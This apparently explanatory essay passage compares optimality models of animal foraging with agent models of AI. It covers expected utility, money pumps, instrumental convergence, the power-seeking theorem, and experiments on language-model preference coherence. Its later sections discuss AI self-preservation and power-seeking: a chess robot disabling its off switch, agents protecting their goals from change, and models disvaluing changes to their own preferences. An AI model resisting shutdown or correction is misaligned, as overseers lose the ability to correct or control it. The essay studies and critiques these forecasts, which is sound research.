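Food in the current patch comes sooner than food in the next patch, which the animal must travel to reach. An animal that discounts later rewards, valuing them less, will therefore stay too long. Psychologists usually measure discounting by offering a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys this standard task and a foraging task in the same sessions.

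In the standard task, the monkeys chose between two bars on a screen. The colour of a bar indicated the amount of liquid and its height indicated the delay, which was up to 6 seconds. A common formula for the value of a reward after a delay of D seconds is

value = reward/(1 + kD),

where a larger k means more impatience. The monkeys' k ranged from 0.38 to 0.77, so a delay of only 1.3 to 2.6 seconds halved the value of a reward.

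In the foraging task, a monkey could stay and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the last. If it left, it waited between 4.8 and 12.8 seconds without a drink, and then the drinks started again at full size. Monkeys as impatient as the first task suggested would have stayed far too long. All four left much sooner, and the marginal value theorem predicted their behaviour better than that impatience did, even though the theorem has no adjustable parameters. When Blanchard and Hayden excluded a few extreme visits, three monkeys still stayed somewhat too long, and the fourth was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum. A monkey's impatience in one task on a given day did not predict its behaviour in the other.

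Blanchard and Hayden attribute the departure from the optimum to the design of the standard task. Every trial takes the same total time, because a shorter wait before the reward means a longer pause after it, and they argue that animals do not understand this pause. Suppose a monkey can have 75 microlitres after 1 second or 135 microlitres after 4 seconds, and each trial lasts 7 seconds. Over the whole trial, the larger reward yields about 19 microlitres a second and the smaller one about 11. But if the monkey counts only the time before the reward, the smaller one seems to yield 75 microlitres a second and the larger one only about 34.

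*Reassessing intertemporal choice* describes the hypothesis that animals evolved to count only the time until the next reward. In a patch, every delay ends in food, so this simple rule leads to the same choices as maximizing the long-run average. The rule fails in the standard task because it ignores the delay after the food. If this is right, choosing the smaller reward in that task is weak evidence that animals fail to maximize their intake in the wild.

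Kane and colleagues reached a different conclusion about their rats. In one experiment they doubled all the rewards and all the delays. In another they moved 3 seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, without changing the total time. Neither change affects the long-run rate of gain from any strategy, but the proposed explanations of overstaying make different predictions:

| Explanation | Rewards and delays doubled | Some waiting moved to before the reward |
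|---|---|---|
| None (the rat maximizes its long-run average) | no change | no change |
| The rat dislikes leaving | no change | no change |
| Larger rewards are worth proportionally less | stays longer | no change |
| The rat underestimates the pause after a reward | stays longer | leaves sooner |
| The rat discounts later rewards | stays longer | leaves sooner |
| **What the rats did** | stayed about 2 presses longer | left about 2 presses sooner |

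Only the last two explanations fit both results. To separate them, Kane and colleagues lengthened the pause after each reward from 3 to 12 seconds for a second group of eight rats. These rats left earlier, as the theorem predicts, so they had noticed the pause. But they overstayed by about the same amount with either pause, whereas both explanations predicted more overstaying with the longer one. The case for discounting therefore depends largely on how well it fitted all the experiments together. The version that fitted best combines a steep discount with a shallow one, which makes it more flexible than the formula for the monkeys. When Kane and colleagues fitted it to a rat's foraging, it also predicted the rat's choices in the standard task fairly well, but it predicted foraging less well when they fitted it to the standard task.

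Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, explain some of the same rat data without discounting. In their model, an animal leaves at random, with a probability that rises as the reward r shrinks:

p(leave) = 1/(1 + e^(c + Br)).

Here B is the weight the animal gives to the current reward, and c is a constant bias towards staying or leaving. An animal whose B is too high for its environment will overstay even if it knows all the rewards exactly. The model reproduced the average stays and their variability in the rats and in two groups of people. But it treats delays before and after the reward the same way, so it cannot explain why the rats left sooner when more of the delay came before the reward.

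The cause may also differ between species and tasks. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* found that some people overstayed in a task where gerbils did not. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, rats overstayed when journeys were short but left too early when journeys were long. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* concludes that overstaying probably has several causes and suggests that rats may be optimizing more than their food intake.

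### Can a new currency rescue any model?

Even discounting future rewards can be optimal. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, point out that taking a smaller reward now can be the better choice when later rewards are uncertain. An optimality model can therefore fit either patience or impatience, given a suitable environment.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected to this kind of flexibility in 1979. They accused biologists of treating nearly every trait as an adaptation and of replacing each failed adaptive explanation with another. According to *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, they directed this criticism at optimality models, and many critics think these models assume selection is all-powerful and ignore its constraints.

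*Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time* (Pierce and Ollason, 1987) made the objection more precise. Suppose a biologist predicts that an animal will feed as fast as it can, but it feeds more slowly because it needs to avoid predators. The biologist can then decide that the animal is really foraging while avoiding predators, and doing so optimally. Pierce and Ollason argue that the same problem affects assumptions about the environment. Biologists learn which features matter to an animal by watching what it does, so they can always find a set of features that makes its behaviour look optimal. Even a successful prediction proves little, because the behaviour may serve some other function, for which it is not optimal.

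Defenders of optimality models accept part of this. John Maynard Smith wrote in 1978, as Pierce and Ollason acknowledge, that such tests assume optimality and examine only what the behaviour is for. In 1990 he and Geoffrey Parker argued that the models test biologists' understanding of the constraints on evolution and do not aim to show that selection produces optimal solutions. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987), in *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*, replied that most of Pierce and Ollason's argument rests on a misinterpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes adaptationism as a research method from the claim that most traits are locally optimal, so a biologist can use the method without accepting the claim.

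This reply works, but if every test assumes optimality, successful predictions do not show that animals are optimal. They support only a particular combination of currency, limits and available options. When a prediction fails, something in that combination is wrong, but we cannot tell which part from the failure alone.

A repair to a model deserves more trust if the modeller measures the new limit separately and the repaired model predicts something new. The explanation of why *E. coli* excretes acetate passed both tests. Basan and colleagues measured how much protein each pathway requires and correctly predicted how several changes to the cell would affect acetate excretion. Other modellers made growth maximization fit the data by capping oxygen uptake at about half the lowest measured limit, so their repair failed the first test.

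Nonacs describes a revised foraging model that led to a new prediction. Bernard Roitberg modelled fruit flies searching trees for fruit to lay eggs on, and included the time of day and the number of eggs each fly was carrying. He compared "optimists", which overestimate how quickly they will find the next patch, with "pessimists", which underestimate it. Small errors made little difference, but large ones harmed pessimists more than optimists. Roitberg therefore predicted that optimism would be more common than pessimism among wild flies, and his observations confirmed it.

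The hypothesis that animals count only the time until the next reward also began as a repair. According to *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, behavioural ecologists proposed it after experiments contradicted the hypothesis that animals maximize long-run intake. It implied that animals ignore the pause after a reward, but Kane and colleagues' rats took the pause into account. Contrary to Pierce and Ollason, then, an experiment can count against a particular hypothesis about what an animal maximizes. Supporters of the next-reward hypothesis could amend it again, but they would have to add another assumption, which someone could then test.

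### Preferences that change when a third option appears

Some animals seem to violate a condition more basic than maximizing food. If an animal assigns a fixed value to each option and chooses the highest, adding option C should not change its preference between A and B. But in experiments that Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly published in the early 2000s, wild rufous hummingbirds shifted their preference between two kinds of artificial flower when a third kind was available. The flowers differed in the amount and sweetness of their sugar solution. Sharoni Shafir, Thomas Waite and Brian Smith found a similar effect in gray jays, which chose between raisins at different depths in a tube.

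Such choices violate the economist's idea of rationality as consistency. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish this from the biologist's idea, which is about whether behaviour increases fitness, and note that adaptive rules can produce inconsistent choices.

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in 2007 that natural selection can favour choices that look irrational. One reason is that a rule can work well where it evolved but badly in a laboratory. Another is that an experimenter may have misjudged the optimum by looking at each choice in isolation, when an animal's survival depends on a series of them.

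An invented example shows how this can happen. A bird has two meals left before nightfall and needs 6 units of food to survive the night. Each time, it can choose among the same options:

| Option | Food | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 units | 0% |
| B | 3 units | 2% |
| C | 4 units | 3% |

If only A and B are available, the bird must choose B twice, at a total risk of about 4%, because any other combination leaves it short of food. If C is also available, its best plan is to choose A once and C once, at a total risk of 3%. Adding C therefore reverses the bird's preference for B over A. No fixed values for A, B and C can explain both patterns, but the bird maximizes its chance of survival in both cases.

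This shows that inconsistent choices can be adaptive, but not that the hummingbirds' and jays' choices were. A 2004 experiment on starlings gives some support to such explanations. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik found that adding a poor third option affected the birds' choices only if it also changed their state, such as how well fed they were. Other cases may be mistakes, or side effects of comparing options instead of valuing each separately.

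### The albatrosses' long flights

Biologists sometimes find an optimality explanation for a pattern that does not exist. In 1996 Gandhimohan Viswanathan and colleagues reported that wandering albatrosses search for food in Lévy flights, a pattern of many short moves and a few extremely long ones. The frequency of a move of length x is proportional to x^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 3. For the albatrosses μ was about 2. In 1999 the group showed mathematically that a value near 2 is best for a searcher that cannot see far and is looking for scarce targets it can revisit. The albatrosses seemed to have evolved the optimal search pattern.

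The evidence depended heavily on the longest flights. If μ is 2, flights of more than 10 hours are 1/10 as common as flights of more than 1 hour. If flight times instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 hour, the longer flights are only about 1/8,000 as common. A few errors among the longest flights can therefore make one pattern look like the other.

The researchers had fitted the birds' legs with devices that recorded when they were wet, and counted each dry period as a flight. In 2007 Andrew Edwards and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, found that the longest "flights" were probably periods when the birds were sitting on their nests before or after a trip. Without these periods, the evidence for Lévy flights disappeared, and more precise recordings from other albatrosses did not show the pattern either.

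The idea later regained some support. In 2012 Nicolas Humphries and colleagues tracked albatrosses with satellite positioning and reported that some individuals' movements did fit a Lévy pattern, up to a maximum length. But even a good fit would not show that selection had favoured a Lévy search rule, because a similar pattern can arise when an animal makes short moves within patches of food and long moves between them, or from the way its prey are scattered.

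### Are organisms agents?

Biologists who use optimality models often describe organisms as agents with goals and strategies. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) defines this as modelling something as if it makes a choice to achieve a goal. Alan Grafen has tried to give this practice a mathematical basis by linking the equations for how genes spread to those for an agent that maximizes its fitness. Critics object that selection does not always maximize fitness, for example when the best behaviour depends on what others do.

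Samir Okasha argues in a 2018 book that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. This condition can fail because some genes get into more than half of an animal's sperm while reducing its fertility, so what benefits these genes harms the rest of the animal.

Godfrey-Smith called the agent view "something of a trap" in 2009. He granted that it can help people find hypotheses, but warned that it misleads them about the foundations of evolution and is hard to stop using. Daniel Dennett replied that he had expected embarrassing examples in Godfrey-Smith's book and found none. Veit agrees that the warning needed examples and tries to supply them.

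In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticize the stronger view that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that biology does not support this view and that evolved feedback mechanisms explain the same behaviour better. They also see no evidence that the view could advance experimental research. Their criticism does not apply to as-if maximizers, which do not need this capacity.

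## What do idealized agent models say that AI systems will do?

People who forecast AI behaviour also describe systems as agents with goals, and often start from a theorem about consistent preferences. The theorem rules out almost no behaviour unless someone specifies which outcomes the agent cares about. With further assumptions, the agent model predicts that capable systems with very different goals will resist shutdown, protect their goals and gather resources. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute those assumptions.

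### The expected-utility theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices under uncertainty amount to maximizing a single quantity. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
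- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and the same holds for any other odds.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another mixture is worse. Someone who would like a dollar but would not accept any risk of death for it, however tiny, violates this axiom.

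The theorem states that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if a utility function can represent its preferences. The agent then always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries, and an apple has a utility of 1 and a cherry 0. By continuity, some gamble between an apple and a cherry is as good to the agent as getting a banana for sure. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of the apple, the banana's utility is 0.7. By independence, the agent doesn't mind swapping a banana in any lottery for this gamble. Every lottery therefore reduces to a chance of an apple, with a cherry otherwise, and the agent prefers the lottery with the highest chance. For example, an even chance of an apple or a banana has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7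 = 0.85.

The utilities in this example come from the agent's preferences, and the theorem does not tell us what those will be.

### Money pumps and the coherence argument

The usual argument that an AI system would satisfy the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose resources for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap it prefers. It starts with A, pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It ends up with A again, three dollars poorer. Philosophers call this cycle a money pump, because a trader could repeat it until the agent has no money left.

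The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument that many AI safety researchers have built on such cases:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
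3. Therefore, such systems will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argued that in both markets and evolution, competitors exploit irrational behaviour, which pushes agents towards rationality. But competitors exploit only the weaknesses they have already found. An AI system that can examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and fix those that don't take too many resources.

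The philosopher Nick Bostrom shares many of Omohundro's worries but is more cautious about this step. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he considers agents whose probabilities are inconsistent, so that a clever bookmaker could sell them a set of bets that is sure to lose. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little by having inconsistent probabilities and may save effort by not fixing them.

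### From consistent goals to shutdown and resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) predicts that advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro describes these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted."

His example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own existence. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it stays on and thinks there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any. Leaving the switch alone gives it 900 expected wins. Disabling the switch gives it 995 if doing so takes as much time as winning five games. The robot will therefore disable the switch, unless leaving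 it alone is also worth more than 95 wins in its utility function.

The argument for protecting goals is similar. A robot that becomes interested in something other than chess will win fewer games, so the change is bad by its present standards. Omohundro mentions a few exceptions, such as an agent that deliberately adopts a desire for revenge to deter attackers.

Bostrom turned these ideas into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limits on what it could ultimately want. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar means. His list is close to Omohundro's but also includes better technology.

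Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and keep checking for ever if doing so used up nothing it valued. But he also says that an agent may not find more resources worth pursuing if it lacks easy ways to gather and use them, or if it faces rivals as strong as itself. Bostrom adds that even if the thesis is true, we could not use it to predict which specific actions an agent will take, because a very intelligent one may think of plans that people would not.

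### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim that Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for in words. The proof applies to a simplified setting called a finite Markov decision process. In this setting, the world has a limited number of states, and the agent's action in each state determines how likely each state is to come next. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The agent always knows which state it is in.

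Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get reward from there onwards, over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s)).

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect starting from state s, with later rewards given less weight. How much less depends on γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

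Suppose an agent can either stay on or let someone shut it down. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in state A or state B. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Staying on has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

The theorem also applies when rewards are not random. For any reward function, it covers every way of reassigning the function's rewards to different states. If the rewards for shutdown, A and B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six arrangements. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should choose shutdown in the two arrangements where shutdown gets the 3, and should stay on in the other four. If staying on led to 1,000 possible final states, all with different rewards, shutdown would be best in only 1 in 1,001 arrangements. Turner and colleagues apply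 this to the video game Pac-Man, where dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

This result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Shutdown is a single state in the example because nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward. Suppose instead that the agent can leave the world in any of three conditions before it shuts down, and that the reward depends on which one. Three of the five final states then involve shutdown, so most arrangements favour shutting down eventually.

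The proof also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, while developers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also acknowledge that real learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), removes the assumption of optimality. Its results cover a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their settings.

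Alexander Turner, who led the work on the original theorem, later became sceptical of some forecasts of this kind. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says there is no good evidence or argument that future language models will threaten humanity without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He worries more about people who turn models into agents and give them large projects.

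### Does maximizing utility rule anything out?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches at random on the floor maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does at each point in its history and 0 to anything else. Yet the robot has no interest in resources or survival. So being an expected-utility maximizer does not by itself imply that a system is dangerous, or even that it pursues goals.

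The same freedom lets an observer describe a money-pumped agent as coherent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller has not made a mistake, because being at home after a trip to Paris is different from never having gone. The agent that paid three dollars to get back to A might similarly have enjoyed the trading. An observer who calls its preferences circular has to assume that A is the same outcome before and after the trades.

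Shah does not deny that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he argues that the theorem does not establish this prediction, which is about people and their methods.

Grace accepts that any behaviour is possible for a consistent agent, but she argues that consistency can still make some behaviour more likely. Behaviour that an observer can rationalize may not fit what is happening inside the system. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because they disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

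Grace's example is an AI assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it originally had for $5. Someone could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant values its user's money and access to the gym, and just weighs them differently each time, both it and its developers have a reason to make it more consistent. More consistent assistants may also outcompete it. Grace expects such changes to produce systems that waste less effort and so pursue their goals more forcefully. She thinks they would rarely produce anything like the twitching robot.

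This answers Shah only if the system already has something like preferences about ordinary outcomes. Grace also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and have not done so. Her argument therefore predicts the direction of change but not its extent or speed.

### Must an advanced agent have complete preferences?

Shah objects that the coherence argument's conclusion has very little content. Thornley instead denies the argument's first premise. He examined the theorems that people cite for it and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

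Thornley considers completeness the most doubtful axiom. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still have no preference with the extra dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences. The album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, but the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

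Someone with such a gap can avoid being exploited by a trader if they never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Without this policy, someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, since they do not prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason, losing a dollar. Someone following the policy would refuse the second swap and keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up. This never requires them to act against their preferences, because they did not prefer the egg to the album.

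Some critics reply that this policy gradually fills the gaps. After choosing the album, the person acts as if it were at least as good as the egg with a dollar, and each further choice settles another comparison. If so, an agent that has made many choices might act much like an expected-utility maximizer. But the utility function it seems to maximize would depend on its early, arbitrary choices, so this reply does little to help predict what the agent will want.

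In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, which are not presented as theorems. Thornley points out that the argument for completeness fails against an agent that follows the policy above, and that the arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. His objection shows that avoiding losses does not guarantee that an agent has a utility function. It does not show that AI systems will have incomplete preferences, or that systems with such preferences would be safe.

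### Useful power and catastrophic power

Even a perfectly consistent agent might not seek much power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help an agent achieve many possible goals, that many agents are likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish it.

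Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, the chess robot leaves its switch alone if it gives enough weight to doing so. Thorstad's argument leaves open whether developers can reliably give an AI system such concerns, but it does mean that anyone who forecasts a catastrophe needs evidence about what training produces, as well as a proof that power is useful.

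*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Thorstad's and Bostrom's. It defends the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that this claim often predicts little, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others. The claim is more informative when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

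### Selection theorems and the goals of a bacterium

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks that better selection theorems could answer some of these objections. These are theorems about which kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection or neural network training, will favour across a broad range of environments. The coherence argument is an early attempt at one, since it is about which agents would survive pressure to avoid losses.

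Most existing selection theorems describe the best possible agent. *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021) suggests that studying optima that a selection process could find is more useful. These optima should be broad, meaning that small changes to the system do little harm. If every slightly different design did badly, neither mutation nor training could reach the best one. They should also be robust, meaning that the system still does well if the environment changes slightly.

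Wentworth expects these conditions to favour systems that plan. Choices fixed in training have to work across all the environments a system might meet, whereas a system that makes its own choices can use information about the environment it is in. This advantage grows as the best action varies more between environments. The argument is informal, and Wentworth presents it as a direction for research. He also doubts that a single utility function correctly describes an agent's goals, and prefers a set of them, one for each of several "subagents". Such an agent could easily have preferential gaps. If one subagent favours the egg and another the album, adding a dollar to the egg may not change the second subagent's preference.

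In a comment on his post, Wentworth asks what the utility function and world model of an *E. coli* bacterium are. He would like a sense in which *E. coli* approximately maximizes expected utility and a rock does not. Some answers make the claim trivial. If the bacterium's utility is 1 whenever it does what it in fact does, it is a perfect maximizer, but a rock with a utility function defined the same way is one too.

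Flux balance analysis shows how much a modeller has to supply to get a testable prediction. The claim that *E. coli* maximizes utility implies nothing about how much oxygen the cell will use. To predict a ratio of oxygen to food that experimenters could check, modellers had to choose growth as the quantity to maximize, list hundreds of reactions, require them to balance, and set limits on the uptake of food and oxygen. The model could not explain overflow metabolism until they added a further limit.

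Flux balance analysis does not give the bacterium any beliefs, and adding them would let modellers explain the same behaviour in more ways. *E. coli* contains more protein for taking in food than it needs on any one food. A modeller could explain this surplus by saying that the cell values only growth and expects its food to change, or that it expects no change but values being prepared. The two explanations imply different utility functions and world models.

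### Which forecasts could fail?

People worried about AI have criticized the work of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Barnett et al. (2025) complain that a prominent book by two such critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on vague theoretical arguments and analogies instead of evidence. Whether or not that complaint is fair, some claims based on the agent model are much easier to test than others.

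| Claim about an AI system | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It maximizes some utility function | nothing, if any function is allowed |
| It has complete and transitive preferences over a stated list of outcomes | lasting cycles, or gaps that a small bonus does not close |
| Its preferences become more consistent as it becomes more capable | capability rises but consistency does not |
| It resists shutdown when shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal | it understands this and could easily prevent shutdown, but does not |
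| It gathers more resources than its task strictly needs | extra resources are cheap and useful to it, but it leaves them alone |
| It would disempower humanity if it could | hard to test safely |

The fourth and fifth claims, from Omohundro and Bostrom, are both qualified. Omohundro predicts drives only where nobody has counteracted them, so a system that accepts shutdown might have had training that counteracted the drive. Bostrom mainly discusses agents far more intelligent than any human, so a weaker system that leaves its off switch alone does not refute him. These conditions are reasonable, but a forecaster should state in advance which training counts as counteracting a drive and how capable a system must be for the claim to apply. Otherwise no result could count against the agent model, which was Pierce and Ollason's complaint about optimal foraging.

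Bostrom's argument has a consequence that researchers can test earlier. He holds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize useful means to their goals. If so, among systems with similar training and equally little reason to accept shutdown, the more capable ones should resist shutdown more often.

Researchers could also vary whether shutdown affects the system's goal. The chess robot has a reason to disable its switch if it has games left to win, but none if it has finished playing or if a copy will win just as many games in its place. A system that resists shutdown for instrumental reasons should stop resisting in the last two cases. If a system resists just as often in those cases, something else is probably causing the behaviour, such as a habit it picked up from stories about robots.

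## Do current AI systems have coherent preferences and goals?

Researchers can already test some of the agent model's predictions, such as the prediction that AI systems' preferences become more consistent as the systems become more capable. Most of the tests use large language models, programs that learn to predict text and that companies train further to act as assistants. A fitted utility function predicts most of their choices between pairs of outcomes, and it tends to do better for more capable models. But closer tests find many inconsistencies, and models do not seem to work harder for outcomes they rank highly. On long tasks, a model's mistakes also tend to differ between attempts, which one would not expect from a system that steadily pursues a wrong goal.

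### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

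They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly from one choice to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z. Suppose x has an average utility 1 higher than y, and each has a variance of 0.5. The language model should then choose x 84% of the time. If the difference is 2, it should choose x 98% of the time. No set of averages can reproduce a preference cycle, so the choices of a model with many cycles would fit badly.

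The fit improved steadily with scale. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as the expected-utility theorem requires. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

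Some of the preferences were probably unintended. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. This resembles the forecast that agents will protect their goals, although the models were only comparing descriptions and had no chance to protect their goals.

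Mazeika and colleagues also estimated an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that the ranking is more than an observer's summary of the choices, but a system can contain information that doesn't drive its behavior.

They interpret the decisiveness of larger models as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. But their method cannot rule out preferential gaps, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to express one. To find a gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes.

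### A hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did improve the options step by step, but they were looking for contradictions rather than gaps. They took outcomes from the same list and used an AI model to write three worse and three better versions of each. One such ladder might start with a country slightly easing its censorship and end with full freedom of the press. They kept 100 ladders after a second AI model checked the order of the steps.

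The test then paired each step 20 times with each of 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers full press freedom to partial freedom, it should choose full freedom over some third outcome at least as often as it chooses partial freedom over that outcome. It should therefore never choose a higher step less often than a lower one against the same statement. A model that chose the seven steps, from lowest to highest, 5%, 10%, 30%, 60%, 55%, 80% and 90% of the time would fail because the rate drops from 60% to 55%.

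Across 16 versions of various models, an average of 59.5% of these series passed. When a model had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one 97% of the time, but it often failed to apply that ranking when comparing the steps with something else.

The test is strict, since one small dip is enough to fail it. Most series still followed a trend, and on average a curve that only rose or only fell accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. This helps explain why the earlier method missed the breaches, because a utility function can predict most choices correctly while getting the order of close neighbours wrong.

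The test is also too lenient in one way, because a flat series passes. A model that always preferred the unrelated statement, no matter how good the step was, would get a perfect score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at 80%, but its average win rates changed little from step to step, and only 58% of its series showed a statistically reliable trend. The smallest GPT-5.4 model, without reasoning, had reliable trends in 86% of its series but passed only 25% of the time. The scores may partly measure how little a model responds to the improvements.

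| Model | Series that passed, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |

Consistency did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, and so did the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with 60%. Reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) greatly raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models. It made little difference to two of the other models in the table and lowered the score of the third.

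A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text scored lowest, at 10%. Training as an assistant may therefore matter more than size. But Ajayi and colleagues read this version's choices from its probabilities instead of counting its answers, and using probabilities could reveal more small dips.

Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on ladders about life and species but only about 40% on those about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. Random noise alone would probably have spread the failures more evenly.

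Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that models that reasoned satisfied the axioms of rational choice more often than models that did not. But a few words in the prompt could change a model's preferences. Without an emotional prompt, a small reasoning model chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly according to their expected value. When the prompt included an instruction to feel mild fear, the model refused every gamble.

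### Do models act on their preferences?

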